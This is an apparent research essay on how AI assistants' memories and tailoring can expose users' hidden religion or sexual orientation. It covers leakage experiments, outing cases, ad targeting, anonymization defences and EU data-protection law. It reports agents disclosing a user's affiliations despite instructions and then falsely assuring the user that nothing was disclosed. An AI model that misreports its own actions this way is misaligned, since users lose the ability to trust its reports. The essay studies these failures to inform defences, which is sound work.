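Here $y_1$ to $y_5$ are five replies written with the sensitive memories, $y_1^{\varnothing}$ to $y_5^{\varnothing}$ are five written without them, and $I$ is 1 if the recipient guesses the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The maximum means that one revealing reply out of five is enough.

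In one case, a woman with diabetes had to confirm her travel dates and mention anything the hotel should know. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a reply requesting a refrigerator suitable for storing insulin. The reply didn't use the word "diabetes", but that was the recipient's first guess. None of the five replies written without the diabetes records led to that guess.

The researchers counted leaks only in the 98 of 100 combinations of trait and message where the reply could serve its purpose without referring to the trait. They ran the whole experiment twice, adding an instruction the second time not to overshare sensitive information. The table shows how often the replies named the trait and how often the recipient's first guess was right.

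| Model | Named the trait | Recipient guessed it | Named it, told not to overshare | Recipient guessed it, told not to overshare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

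The instruction nearly stopped three of the models from naming traits, but the recipient could still guess between an eighth and a fifth of the traits. With three guesses instead of one, the recipient did a little better, reaching 25.2 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol. The instruction barely harmed the replies, as the share that met all the user's real needs fell by at most 2.3 percentage points. Without the instruction, giving GPT-6.1 Sol more time to reason cut the rate at which it named traits from 18.1 to 4.9 per cent, but with the instruction, the recipient's success stayed between 21 and 25 per cent however long the model reasoned.

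These models often revealed users' traits by adding unprompted requests, such as one for somewhere quiet to pray, because a memory suggested that the user would appreciate them. Supporters of adaptation want models to anticipate users' needs in this way, and it does no harm when only the user reads the result.

Huang and colleagues also tested memories that didn't name the sensitive trait. Most of the original memories did, so they removed the name and kept the rest, for example by listing medical supplies without the diagnosis. Under the instruction not to overshare, removing the name barely changed the recipient's success with GPT-6.1 Sol's replies, which went from 21.0 to 20.6 per cent. When the memories were bare statements such as "The person has type 1 diabetes", it fell to 14.0 per cent. The details around a trait were therefore more revealing than its name. This is better evidence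 than the experiments with stated identities that a model can act on an unstated trait.

These percentages are based on five replies, so they are higher than the rate for a single reply. For GPT-6.1 Sol under the instruction, the average rate for a single reply must be between about 5 per cent, if every combination was equally risky, and 21 per cent, if some combinations always revealed the trait and the others never did. This range ignores the correction for lucky guesses.

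Leakage is also a difference between two rates, but an observer needs their ratio to judge how convincing a clue is. If the recipient guesses a trait 22 per cent of the time with the sensitive memories and 1 per cent of the time without them, the leakage is 21 points and the likelihood ratio is 22. If the rates were 61 and 40 per cent, the leakage would still be 21 points, but the ratio would be only about 1.5. InferPriv is therefore a better guide to how often models leave clues than to how convincing those clues are.

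The recipient in the test was a language model instructed to look for private traits. A busy hotel clerk probably wouldn't look for them, but a colleague from the user's mosque might. The averages cover all ten traits, so they don't show how often models revealed religion in particular, and the test didn't include sexual orientation or leaving a religion. Something missing from a message might expose an apostate. If her colleagues believe she keeps her faith's dietary rules but the assistant remembers that she has stopped, it could accept the standard menu without making the dietary request they expect.

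In Jarin and colleagues' trial, Gemini sent emails for an invented user and disclosed to the recipients, in plain words, that he had come out as gay and that his family had then cut him off and disinherited him. It disclosed 59 of the 83 details about him at least once, with an overall leakage rate of 31.9 per cent. The researchers present this as a proof of concept. The threat they describe includes outside text written by an attacker to manipulate the assistant, so the rate for everyday email could be much lower.

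An agent can disclose a trait without writing to anybody. Shahriar and colleagues had agents read a private fact about the user on one website and then do an unrelated task on another. The user had told them not to pass personal details to any website. In one example, an agent looked up the user's role in a trade union and later registered the user for a community event, where registering through the union or as an individual worked equally well. Agents that had read the union's records chose the union 90.3 per cent of the time, and anyone running the event's website could see that choice in its log.

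Across 20 such situations, agents carrying a secret gave it away in 61.1 per cent of sessions. The secrets included membership of religious, political, union and legal-aid organisations. These affiliations leaked less often than personal attributes and account settings, but more often than which services the user had accounts with. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent then assured the user that it had disclosed nothing. A closeted man may not know that his agent used a gay sports club to sign him up for a charity run.

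### Seized phones and purchased data

Police who take someone's phone can read whatever is on it. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that security forces in the Middle East and North Africa had entrapped LGBT people on social media and dating apps, extorted and outed them, and used illegitimately obtained photos and chats to prosecute them. Xtra's *New report describes ‘harrowing’ consequences of digital targeting of LGBTQ+ people* says the research included 120 interviews covering Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Tunisia. The consequences included solitary confinement and sexual assault. Private individuals as well as officials targeted people online.

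The full report, *All This Terror Because of a Photo* (2023), opens with Yazid, a 27-year-old gay man from Egypt. Police took his phone and held him until four in the morning without food or water. He then discovered that one of the officers was a man he had met on the dating app Grindr. The police beat him until he signed papers saying he practised "debauchery".

Such searches are common among the people researchers have spoken to. The Record's *LGBTQ+ people in Middle East and North Africa* describes a project, led by the digital rights organisation Article 19, that reached more than 5,200 people in eight countries. Half of the LGBTQ+ people interviewed said police had seized their devices. The share among all LGBTQ+ people in these countries may be lower, because people who have had trouble with the police are probably more likely to talk to a rights organisation.

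Officers did all this without an assistant, by reading chats, looking at photographs and lying about who they were. An assistant's saved profile would make their work easier, because they could read a line such as "User has a boyfriend" in a second instead of spending days on a year of messages. The profile would also still be there after some of the precautions people take, such as deleting a dating app before they travel.

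Authorities and employers can access a user's conversations without taking her phone. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) lists workplace tools and legal proceedings among the ways other people can see a user's chats. A user who asks about her faith on a work account may reveal it to her employer.

Commercial data can expose people the police have no interest in. In July 2021, Monsignor Jeffrey Burrill resigned as general secretary of the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), a Catholic news site called the Pillar had obtained information based on data Grindr collects from its users. Catholic News Agency reports that the Pillar described its source as "commercially available records", which it had matched to Burrill's mobile device.

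Burrill later sued Grindr for failing to protect his data. His lawsuit claims that a non-profit, Catholic Laity and Clergy for Renewal, bought the data and gave it to the Pillar. *A priest sues Grindr after he was outed, his lawsuit says* reports that his lawyer says the bishops' conference asked him to resign after learning about it, while a conference spokeswoman had said that the decision was his. The non-profit has reportedly spent at least US$4 million identifying priests who use gay dating apps and has shared its findings with bishops across the country, according to CathNews.

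Burrill had at least used the app, and may have told it about himself, so his case didn't involve software guessing his orientation from harmless text. It is relevant to assistants because a record made for one purpose left the company that held it and reached his employer. A person's profile at an AI company would be at least as revealing, though that doesn't mean anyone can buy it.

All these cases concern sexuality. The closest religious parallel already described is the case of Mubarak Bala, whom Nigerian police arrested over social media posts. He had publicly renounced Islam, so nobody had to infer his beliefs. A hidden apostate has made no such statement, but a saved profile could reveal that they had left their religion.

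### Advertisements that follow the trait

Web advertising has raised the same worry for more than a decade. *XRay* (2014) tested whether the contents of people's emails affected the advertisements they saw. It compared accounts containing different emails and looked for advertisements that appeared mainly in accounts with a particular email. Emails about homosexuality, pregnancy, divorce and debt all attracted advertisements. Most of the advertisements were harmless or positive, but even a supportive advertisement for gay readers could expose a closeted user if someone else saw the screen.

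In tests on mobile phones, *An Empirical Study of Mobile Ad Targeting* (2015) found signs that advertisers chose advertisements based on earlier activity on the same device or network, though it couldn't establish how. If advertisers do use network activity, a son's searches at home could affect which advertisements his father sees on his own phone.

Advertisers can also learn about people. Facebook used to assign users "ad preferences", topics it believed would interest them, including "Homosexuality". *Does Facebook Use Sensitive Data for Advertising Purposes?* (2019) found that Facebook had given this label to 620,000 people in Nigeria, 2.35 per cent of its users there, and urged the company to stop using it in countries where being gay is illegal. The label was only a guess about interests, so many of these people were presumably straight.

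An advertiser who pays to reach people with a particular label doesn't get their names, but knows that anyone who responds probably has that label. *Facebook Use of Sensitive Data for Advertising in Europe* (2018) warned that a hostile group could use such ads to insult these people or lure them into identifying themselves. The ads would be cheap, since the study's own harmless campaign reached 26,458 people for €35.

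These studies describe advertising systems from 2014 to 2019. So far, researchers have raised more concerns about chatbots that carry advertising than they have tested. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants considered a free chatbot that chooses advertisements based on what users confide in it. They feared that it might exploit a coming-out story to sell things, or steer queer users towards hostile services and away from supportive ones. They also cited research showing that advertising systems can promote conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The workshop was small and the chatbot hypothetical, so these harms are plausible, but we don't know how often they occur.

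A single advertisement is probably weak evidence about the person it is shown to, because people see hundreds that have nothing to do with them. The risk of exposure grows when ads repeat the same theme, or when an assistant puts a recommendation into its own answer, where it looks less like advertising.

### Advice that leads users to expose themselves

The routes described so far all give an observer information without the user's agreement. An assistant could also persuade users to reveal their secret themselves.

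Take the gay student who worries about disappointing his devout Catholic parents. If the assistant suggests he talk to his mother or the parish priest, it may be right about his family's religion but wrong about what religion means to him and how his family would react. If he follows the advice and the priest asks what is troubling him, his parents could soon find out. Deleting the chat afterwards won't help, because they can find out without ever seeing it.

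When Bala told people that he had left Islam, his father had him confined to a psychiatric ward. Advice to confide in a parent is good for most worried students, but it could have been disastrous for him.

There is little direct evidence for this route. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, advised a Catholic drawn to agnosticism to speak to spiritual leaders, but the user had told the model about both positions. GO Magazine reports that the LGBTQ advocacy organisation GLAAD found that Llama 4 had previously recommended conversion therapy, even though Meta's rules for its platforms forbid content offering it. This shows that a model has directed users towards people who might harm them, but not that it did so because it guessed anyone's beliefs wrongly.

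An assistant can avoid much of this danger without knowing the user's religion. Before suggesting that someone confide in a relative or a priest, it could ask whether they have someone they trust, or suggest considering how the relative or priest might react. Neither would inconvenience a believer much.

### No confirmed outing by an assistant

A brief search of news reports and the web found no confirmed case of a chat assistant outing a user. This is only mildly reassuring, because people whose families have discovered that they are gay have good reason not to tell a journalist, as publicity would out them to others. They may also never learn what gave them away, since a mother who saw an odd answer on a laptop can say that she always suspected.

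The closest example is a third-hand story about a date in New York. Techlusive's *He brought ChatGPT on the date, it exposed his secret life* (2026) recounts a dating coach's post about a man in his late forties who kept consulting ChatGPT over dinner. He handed his date the phone and told her to ask it anything about him. She asked what it liked about him that it wouldn't tell anyone else, and it praised him as a caring husband and father, though he hadn't mentioned a wife or children to her.

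No one seems to have verified the story, and the secret in it was a marriage, not a religion or sexuality. It is still believable because it involves only things assistants already do. The assistant remembered information about the phone's owner and could not tell that someone else was typing.

Conversations with an assistant have reached strangers. In 2025, Meta's AI app had a public feed called Discover where anyone could read other users' chats. 404 Media found personal and sensitive details there and could easily link the chats to real people in almost every case, because users logged in with their Instagram or Facebook accounts. Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025) blamed the app's design for not making clear that chats were going public, and more than 10,000 people signed its petition for changes. Neither reports that the feed outed anyone. The users had written those messages themselves,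 so tailoring didn't cause the exposure.

Older technologies give some idea of what could follow if it did happen. Besides the arrests in Egypt and Burrill's resignation, there have been organised campaigns to out queer people, which Tomasev and colleagues say ruined some victims' lives and led others to kill themselves. They note that these campaigns have been fairly small so far, but worry that AI could make them much larger.

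### Easier evidence, and someone to talk to

A sceptic can object that this attention to greetings and refrigerators is misplaced, because observers usually have better evidence. If the woman has typed "I don't believe any more" into the laptop, her brother can scroll up and read it, which tells him far more than a clue with a likelihood ratio of 20. Most of the harm Human Rights Watch described came from chats and photographs that needed no interpretation.

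Data about a user's friends can also reveal the user's sexuality. Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014), in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, studied Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook. They took about a million users who had said whether they were interested in men, women or both, hid this information for some of them, and trained a program to predict it from what was known about their friends. Lesbian women made up about 2 per cent of the sample. At best, 60 per cent of the women the program labelled as lesbian were lesbian, which implies a likelihood ratio of more than 70. But it found no more than about 4 per cent of the lesbian women in the sample. A list of friends was therefore stronger evidence than the invented secular answer for a few people, but useless for most.

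Sarigol and colleagues conclude that privacy depends partly on what a person's friends disclose. A closeted man who stopped using assistants could still be at risk from his friends' profiles. But like other researchers, they could test their program only on people who had declared their orientation somewhere, and people who hide it may also be more careful about their friends.

The objection is right about the most common dangers, so a user's first worry should probably be who can open the chat log. But some people see what the assistant writes without seeing the log, such as the recipient of an email or the operator of a website where an agent makes a booking. Users can also delete a conversation and still get answers that draw on it. And if a user has never stated the secret, the log may contain only scattered hints, such as a question about God in March and one about renting a room in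 May. Her brother could read both without suspecting anything, but if the assistant connects them and offers advice on life after religion, he could infer from that advice that she has left her faith.

The sceptic's stronger argument is that an assistant may be the safest confidant some people in hiding have. The woman can't ask her parents, and a friend might tell someone. People who know her could see a post in an online forum, and a visit to a counsellor is hard to explain. An assistant can help her at any hour, as often as she likes, to decide whether to tell anyone, plan how she would live if her family threw her out, and find out what the law says about apostasy before she does anything rash. It has to take her situation into account to be useful, so a rule against all tailoring would hurt her more than it would hurt a believer.

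Researchers have barely studied how much people in hiding rely on assistants in this way. Uncloseted Media interviewed Lake, a lesbian who uses ChatGPT as a companion and says it understands her in a way no one else has. Her account shows how strong such an attachment can be, but she put her relationship status on Facebook, which suggests she has less to hide than the woman with the laptop. Hardly any of the messages Zaman and Garimella collected from four countries were about sexual orientation, either because few people there want to discuss it with an assistant or because many want to but are afraid to.

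The sceptic's two arguments are also in tension. An assistant is a good confidant because users can tell it things they have told nobody else, but those confessions then become the easy evidence in the chat log that the first argument describes. A friend who knew the woman's secret would probably keep quiet if her brother started asking questions, whereas an assistant may answer him as though he were her unless its developer has prevented it.

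## Whether technical safeguards remove the danger

Safeguards against exposure can come from the user, from software that edits a message before an assistant receives it, or from the company that runs the assistant. Researchers have tested examples of each, but nearly always on traits such as age, gender and location, so it is partly guesswork how well they would hide someone's religion or sexuality.

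### Rewriting a message

Users can keep clues out of their writing only if they recognise them. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested this skill on 240 adults in the United States. Each participant read four short invented comments and judged which of eight traits, such as age, occupation or place of birth, a language model could infer from each one. Every comment revealed one trait, which participants spotted 48 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for random answers. They did best on location (67 per cent) and worst on occupation (21 per cent).

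The researchers then named the trait and asked participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28 per cent of the rewrites worked. This is discouraging for people hiding their religion or sexuality, who also know what they want to conceal but not which of their words reveal it. One comment described a palace in Munich, its ornate halls and the ghost of an executed monarch. The researchers gave ChatGPT the same task, and it replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace", but a model could still infer the city. One participant succeeded by also removing the monarch and the ornate halls.

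Most participants paraphrased, but in a sample of 124 rewrites this worked 37 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for deleting the revealing part and 67 per cent for replacing it with something more general. These rates are too high because the researchers chose roughly equal numbers of successes and failures. The difference between the methods is still believable, since a paraphrase often keeps the clue and changes only the words around it. Successful rewrites changed the original meaning more than failed ones did, though usually not by much.

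ChatGPT disguised half of the comments successfully after one simple instruction. But anyone who asks ChatGPT to disguise a message has already sent the original to OpenAI, and it probably remains in the chat log.

Dash and colleagues, who examined ChatGPT's saved memories, propose a more modest kind of rewriting called an *attribution shield*, which keeps the topic but removes the link to the user. For example, "How do I avoid headaches while fasting?" becomes a question about how someone who is fasting can avoid them. Their software predicts what memory a message would produce and suggests wording that attributes less to the user. They tried it on about 36 messages that had led ChatGPT to save a memory. GPT-4o rated the rewordings less revealing than the originals in 94 per cent of cases for one version of the tool and in all cases for another. Two of the researchers found that the answers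 stayed useful in 87 to 91 per cent of cases.

These tests compared wordings but didn't establish whether ChatGPT would still have saved a memory. A system that assumes people ask about themselves could save the same memory. The woman's brother might make that assumption too if he saw the question on her laptop, where asking how "a person who has stopped believing" should tell her parents reveals almost as much as asking the same question with "I".

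Rewriting also protects only one message at a time, so the risk of exposure grows with each message. If each rewritten message still had a 5 per cent chance of revealing the trait, the chance of at least one in 50 independent messages revealing it would be about 92 per cent.

### Software that rewrites until the guess fails

The simplest privacy software uses *entity removal*, which masks names, addresses, employers and similar details in a message. This hides who wrote the message, but many clues to a person's traits aren't entities of this kind. The Reddit user who mentioned a "hook turn" gave no place name to mask, but GPT-4 still inferred that he lived in Melbourne.

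Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, compare several kinds of protection. GPT-4o correctly inferred 71 per cent of the traits in a set of invented comments. Masking entities with a Microsoft service left accuracy at 56 per cent. (The second figure comes from an earlier study that used GPT-4, so the comparison is rough.)

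*Adversarial anonymization* is a stronger method that sets two models against each other. *GRASP* (2026) describes one model that reads the text and guesses the writer's private traits, with a confidence score for each, and another that edits the text to remove the clues that revealed them. The two steps then repeat. With the ghost story, the first round might remove the name of the palace and the next round the monarch.

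Yan, Liang and colleagues improved the method by also giving the rewriting model a list of the words that a model's internal attention scores mark as most important to the guess, and a step-by-step explanation of how a model could reach that guess. They call this version TRACE. The table shows how often two models still inferred the right trait after GPT-4o had rewritten comments from two collections.

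| Text | GPT-4o, first collection | Gemini 2.5 Pro, first collection | GPT-4o, second collection | Gemini 2.5 Pro, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71% | 68% | 71% | 68% |
| Adversarial anonymization | 26% | 26% | 42% | 44% |
| TRACE | 27% | 24% | 34% | 35% |

Both methods blocked many more inferences than entity removal did, but the models still inferred between a quarter and nearly half of the traits. Another model rated the usefulness of TRACE's text based on whether it kept the meaning, read well and avoided invented details. The text scored about 87 out of 100 when GPT-4o did the rewriting and about 81 when the older GPT-3.5 did.

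Another method, RPS, adds a short string of text that makes a model decline to guess. Together with TRACE, it cut accuracy on open models from around 50 per cent to below 5. In a stricter test, which assumed that someone whose model refused would guess at random instead, accuracy was about 13 to 18 per cent. Finding the string requires the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, so Yan, Liang and colleagues didn't use RPS on GPT-4o or Gemini. RPS is also meant for public comments, where the writer doesn't need an answer from the model. In a request to an assistant, a string designed to cause refusals could prevent the user from getting help.

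With Llama 2 as the guessing model, TRACE cut accuracy from 84 to 15 per cent for place of birth, but only from 79 to 53 per cent for gender and from 51 to 41 per cent for income. A model choosing from only a few options will often be right by luck, so 53 per cent for gender may mean that the rewritten text revealed almost nothing about it. Religion is harder still to assess this way, because a model that always guesses the majority faith can score well even if the software has deleted the entire message. A useful test would have to check whether the rewritten text changes the estimated odds that a person has left that faith.

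The method can also stop too early for someone hiding among the majority. If the guessing model classifies the woman as a believer, the software leaves her message unchanged because the guess is already wrong. That is safe as long as no later reader has more information about her than the model had, but her brother and an assistant with a year of her chats both have much more.

Software of this kind should ideally run on the user's own device, because otherwise another company sees the original message. But *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that this approach is prone to "utility collapse" with smaller local models, meaning the rewritten text is no longer much use. *GRASP* trains one model to guess traits, rewrite text and judge whether the meaning survives, which may make the rewriting less destructive.

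Another option is to keep the user's profile on the device. In *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026), the company's model drafts an answer without seeing the profile, and a smaller model on the user's device adapts it. The company learned little beyond what the question itself revealed. But answers took 16 to 26 seconds on average, and the paper advises people who worry about what their questions reveal to avoid models on a company's servers. This design would also store the woman's profile on the laptop her brother borrows instead of with a distant company.

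### Refusing to state a guess

A company can train its assistant to refuse when someone asks what religion or sexual orientation a user has. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, tested similar refusals by playing recordings of people's voices to 13 models and asking about eight traits. GPT-4o-Audio always refused to estimate a speaker's weight, but it refused 94 per cent of the time for income, 63 per cent for gender and 20 per cent for health. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 46 per cent of the time for income and 1 per cent for gender. Most of the open models hardly ever refused. The traits did not include religion or sexual orientation, and these models have newer successors, but the results show that a model can protect one trait well and another badly.

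A model that always refused to state a user's religion or sexuality could still use its guess, because the internal numbers that represent the user help determine every word of its answers. Training the model to refuse that question doesn't necessarily change those numbers or their effect on other answers, such as advice about fasting or a message to a hotel. In the InferPriv experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol stopped naming users' sensitive traits when told not to overshare, but its messages still revealed some of them.

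*User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, reports a similar effect when models were told who the user was. When the user was named as a well-known AI researcher, Claude Sonnet 5 was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would. For one researcher, the drop was 5 points. Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison on 24 models using that researcher's name. Most became less confident, but the newest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity in less than 3 per cent of their written reasoning, compared with 30 per cent for the older Claude Opus 4.5.

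These shifts are small, and the models received the names instead of inferring anything. But a developer who looked for tailoring in the newest models' reasoning would have missed nearly all of it. To find out whether a user's religion affects answers, developers need to compare the answers directly.

Kaneko and colleagues tested an instruction not to bring up traits that users hadn't raised. This instruction may work better than a refusal because it covers ordinary conversation as well as direct questions about the user.

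### Keeping the trait out of memory

A company could bar its assistant from saving anything about religion or sexuality unless the user asks it to. OpenAI promised to do roughly this and relied on training, but ChatGPT still saved sensitive information without being asked. A separate filter that checked every entry before the assistant stored it would probably be more reliable.

The filter would have to cover everything the assistant can draw on. Jarin and colleagues found that assistants can disclose details that their memory pages don't list, so a filter that covered only the memory page would make users feel safer without changing what a relative could learn by asking the assistant.

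A filter would also have to catch more than named traits, because other details can reveal a trait that is never named, as they did in InferPriv. A filter that looked for the word "atheist" would keep a note that the woman had asked about arguments against the existence of God, and another that she was looking for a room to rent. If it removed every such note, it would also discard things she might want the assistant to remember, such as how much rent she can afford.

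Keeping a user's profile hidden doesn't remove the danger. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that deal with other people on a user's behalf. They found that outsiders could infer what an agent had retained about its user from its choices, without seeing the stored profile. Stronger controls reduced the leakage, but the agents also became worse at tailoring tasks to their users.

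### Suppressing what the model infers

Since the guess consists of numbers inside the model, a company could try to remove it there. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, did this for race, gender and age. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in whether they contained hints about the user, such as a cultural reference or a hobby, and ended each one by asking for five films. The average difference between the model's internal numbers in the two versions gave them a direction, $v$, for each trait. They then removed that direction while the model was answering:

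$$h' = h - \alpha \langle v, h \rangle v$$

Here $h$ is the list of internal numbers, $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $\langle v, h \rangle$ measures how far $h$ points along $v$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes exactly that part of $h$, and a larger value makes $h$ point the opposite way along $v$.

The researchers compared removing the direction with telling the model to ignore demographics. At the strongest setting, removal changed the recommendations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 2.5 to 9.2 times as much as the instruction did. In another small model, Mistral, the instruction backfired slightly in three of six tests, moving the recommendations towards the user's apparent identity. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 percentage points.

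The method is imprecise, however. Yan, Wu and Le tested it on 18 cases in which the user had hinted at two traits, removing one trait each time. Films associated with the removed trait became significantly less common in only seven cases, and the other trait's films were unaffected in just three of those. Removing race from Qwen3-8B also suppressed recommendations based on age, which the researchers say could be harmful because children should get films suitable for them. Similarly, removing religion might mean that the man buying a flat no longer gets the advice about interest-free finance that his earlier questions had pointed to.

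Yan, Wu and Le didn't check whether a program could still recover the trait from the model's internal numbers afterwards. Film recommendations could become neutral while other kinds of answers still reflected the trait.

A company also has to find the right direction to remove. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes on introductions in which users either stated a trait or gave no information about it, then used the probes to push the model towards "no information". In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes trained on stated traits detect traits a model has only inferred. The probes' F1 score, averaged equally across labels, was 0.98 or 0.99 when users had stated the trait, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.66 to 0.72 on them.

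A developer who located religion in a model by having users type "I am a Muslim" might therefore remove the stated trait and leave much of the inferred one. The inferred trait is the danger for someone who has told the assistant nothing about her faith. Holmov and colleagues also found that traits are hard to separate. Their attempts to change what Llama 3.1 inferred about one trait succeeded 78 per cent of the time, but the model's answers about the other 12 traits also changed 37 per cent of the time.

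All this work used small open models. A company could apply these methods to its own larger models, but users can't, so they would have to take the company's word that the methods worked.

### The same answer for everyone

A company could also design its assistant so that private information can't affect the answer. The model would receive the question and perhaps the user's country, but no profile or past chats. An observer could then learn nothing from the answer that they couldn't learn from the question and country. The company wouldn't have to list every sensitive trait, work out who has one, or rely on the model to keep private information out of its answers.

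This protects less than it seems to, because the wording of a question can also contain clues. If the woman writes differently from her brother, the model could still infer something from her style and answer her differently. A company could reduce this risk by first rewriting each question in standard wording, much as the attribution shield does. Follow-up questions are harder to protect because the model needs the earlier conversation to understand them, and that conversation may also contain hints.

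How much usefulness is lost when a model can't draw on a user's history depends on the question. When Dash and colleagues had ChatGPT answer their 36 messages again without the earlier conversation, the new answers were about as similar to the originals as answers to reworded messages were, and the researchers saw no significant loss. But an overall similarity score could easily miss the absence of one line about home finance. The loss is large for questions that depend on memory. Even the stricter memory selection that Pulipaka and colleagues tried made models miss nearly all the helpful memories.

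A less drastic version would let memories about allergies or programming languages through and apply the strict rule only to religion and sexuality. The company would then be relying on a filter again, so it would need to test the result. A suitable method from *ConMem* (2026) has a model answer the same question with and without a particular memory, then has another model label the difference as *utility*, *unnecessary*, *neutral* or *risk*. A change counts as *utility* if it is relevant, is supported by the earlier conversation, and doesn't go too far.

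Those labels would need adjusting for information that users keep secret. A few lines about building a life after religion could be relevant, well supported and modest, and still be what the woman's brother notices. For memories that hint at faith or sexuality, only *neutral* should count as a pass unless the user has asked for tailoring.

The safeguards close different routes to exposure:

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it leaves open |
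|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a message, by hand or with software | Some inferences from that message | Whatever the topic gives away, and clues in older messages |
| Refusing to state a guess | A relative learning the guess by asking the assistant | Tailored answers, messages to other people, the saved profile |
| Keeping the trait out of memory | A profile that relatives, employers or police could read, and tailoring in later chats | The chat log, and tailoring within one conversation |
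| Suppressing the trait inside the model | Some tailored answers, and perhaps some revealing messages to others | The chat log and the saved profile |
| Answering from the question alone | Clues that a relative gets by comparing answers | The chat log, advertisements based on past chats, and tasks that need personal details, such as booking a hotel |

None of these safeguards stops a model from giving every user the same dangerous advice, such as telling anyone who is worried to confide in their parents. To prevent that, the company has to change the advice itself.

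None of them hides what the user typed, either. A temporary chat or a separate password would do more than anything in the table to stop the woman's brother from seeing her questions, unless her family insists on seeing everything.

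## How data protection law treats an inferred religion or sexuality

European law treats a guess about someone's religion or sexual orientation as sensitive data, even if the guess is wrong. A company therefore needs a specific legal reason to make or keep such a guess. This protects a woman who shares a laptop with her family from the company behind her AI assistant, but much less from her brother or from a government that punishes apostasy.

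### Article 9 and its exceptions

The GDPR covers almost anything a company does with personal data, including collecting, storing, using and disclosing it. Article 9 bans all of this for data that reveals "religious or philosophical beliefs" or concerns a person's sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Lawyers generally take philosophical beliefs to include atheism, so the ban also protects people who have left a religion without joining another. Article 9 doesn't list gender identity, as European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* points out.

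Companies also need an ordinary legal ground for using personal data, such as a contract or a legitimate interest. But that ground doesn't lift the ban in Article 9, so a company can't justify guessing a user's faith just by showing that the guess improves the answers.

Most of the exceptions are for bodies such as hospitals, employers, courts and churches, so a chat assistant would probably have to rely on explicit consent. The Advocate General's opinion in *Schrems v Meta* (2024) sets out the GDPR's conditions for consent, including that withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Consent may also be invalid if a company requires people to agree to something its service doesn't need before they can use it. If an assistant asks the man buying a flat whether it may remember that he avoids interest for religious reasons, a clear yes would probably be enough. If he only types "I'm a Muslim",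 he hasn't clearly agreed to let the company save that information.

An assistant would have to ask all its users for consent before guessing anyone's religion or sexuality, so that the request would not reveal a guess.

Another exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public", but it doesn't cover private chats, and one public statement doesn't bring a person's other data under it. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, mentioned at a public event that he was gay. He had been getting advertisements aimed at gay people, although his Facebook profile didn't state his orientation. In October 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that his remark did not entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation, gathered outside its platform, to target advertisements at him.

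### A spouse's name

Lithuania required the heads of organisations that received public money to declare their private interests, and published much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. The head of one such organisation, known in the court papers as OT, had not filed a declaration and challenged the ethics commission's finding against him. A spouse's name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers can deduce something about a man's sexual orientation if his spouse has a man's name.

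In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), the CJEU had to decide whether this was enough to bring the name under Article 9. The GDPR restricts data "revealing" beliefs but data "concerning" sexual orientation, and "concerning" could imply a more direct link. On that reading, the ban would cover clues to a person's faith but not to their sexuality. The court rejected the distinction, partly because the GDPR itself defines data "concerning health" as data that reveals something about a person's health. It held that publishing data "liable to disclose indirectly the sexual orientation of a natural person" falls under Article 9.

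An assistant's saved guess about a user's religion or sexuality is easier to classify than the spouse's name, because the company has already made the deduction and recorded it. The messages behind the guess are harder to classify, because Article 9 might cover almost every chat log if it applied to any text from which a model could deduce a protected trait.

The CJEU set a limit in *Case C-474/24* (2026), which concerned athletes whom Austria had banned for doping. It held that publishing a ban does not, in principle, reveal anything about an athlete's health, and that even naming the drug generally does not. But the drug's name could reveal an illness when combined with other information about the athlete. By the same reasoning, the woman's question about headaches may not be sensitive alone, but it could become so once a memory feature combines it with last month's question about God.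 This is an analogy, since neither ruling concerned a chat assistant.

### Uncertain and wrong guesses

Companies can't avoid Article 9 by attaching a probability to a guess. In *Lindenapotheke*, a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, the CJEU held that a customer's order for medicine was health data even though the customer might have been buying it for somebody else.

In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU held that the ban in Article 9 applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. The ban therefore protects a devout student whom an assistant labels an unbeliever. If it covered only correct guesses, people would have to confirm that a guess was right to claim protection.

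A person whom a company has labelled wrongly can ask it to correct the label. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* describes a 2025 ruling, *Deldits*, that a public authority must correct its record of a person's gender identity if the person shows that the record is inaccurate. Belief is hard to prove, so asking for deletion will often be easier.

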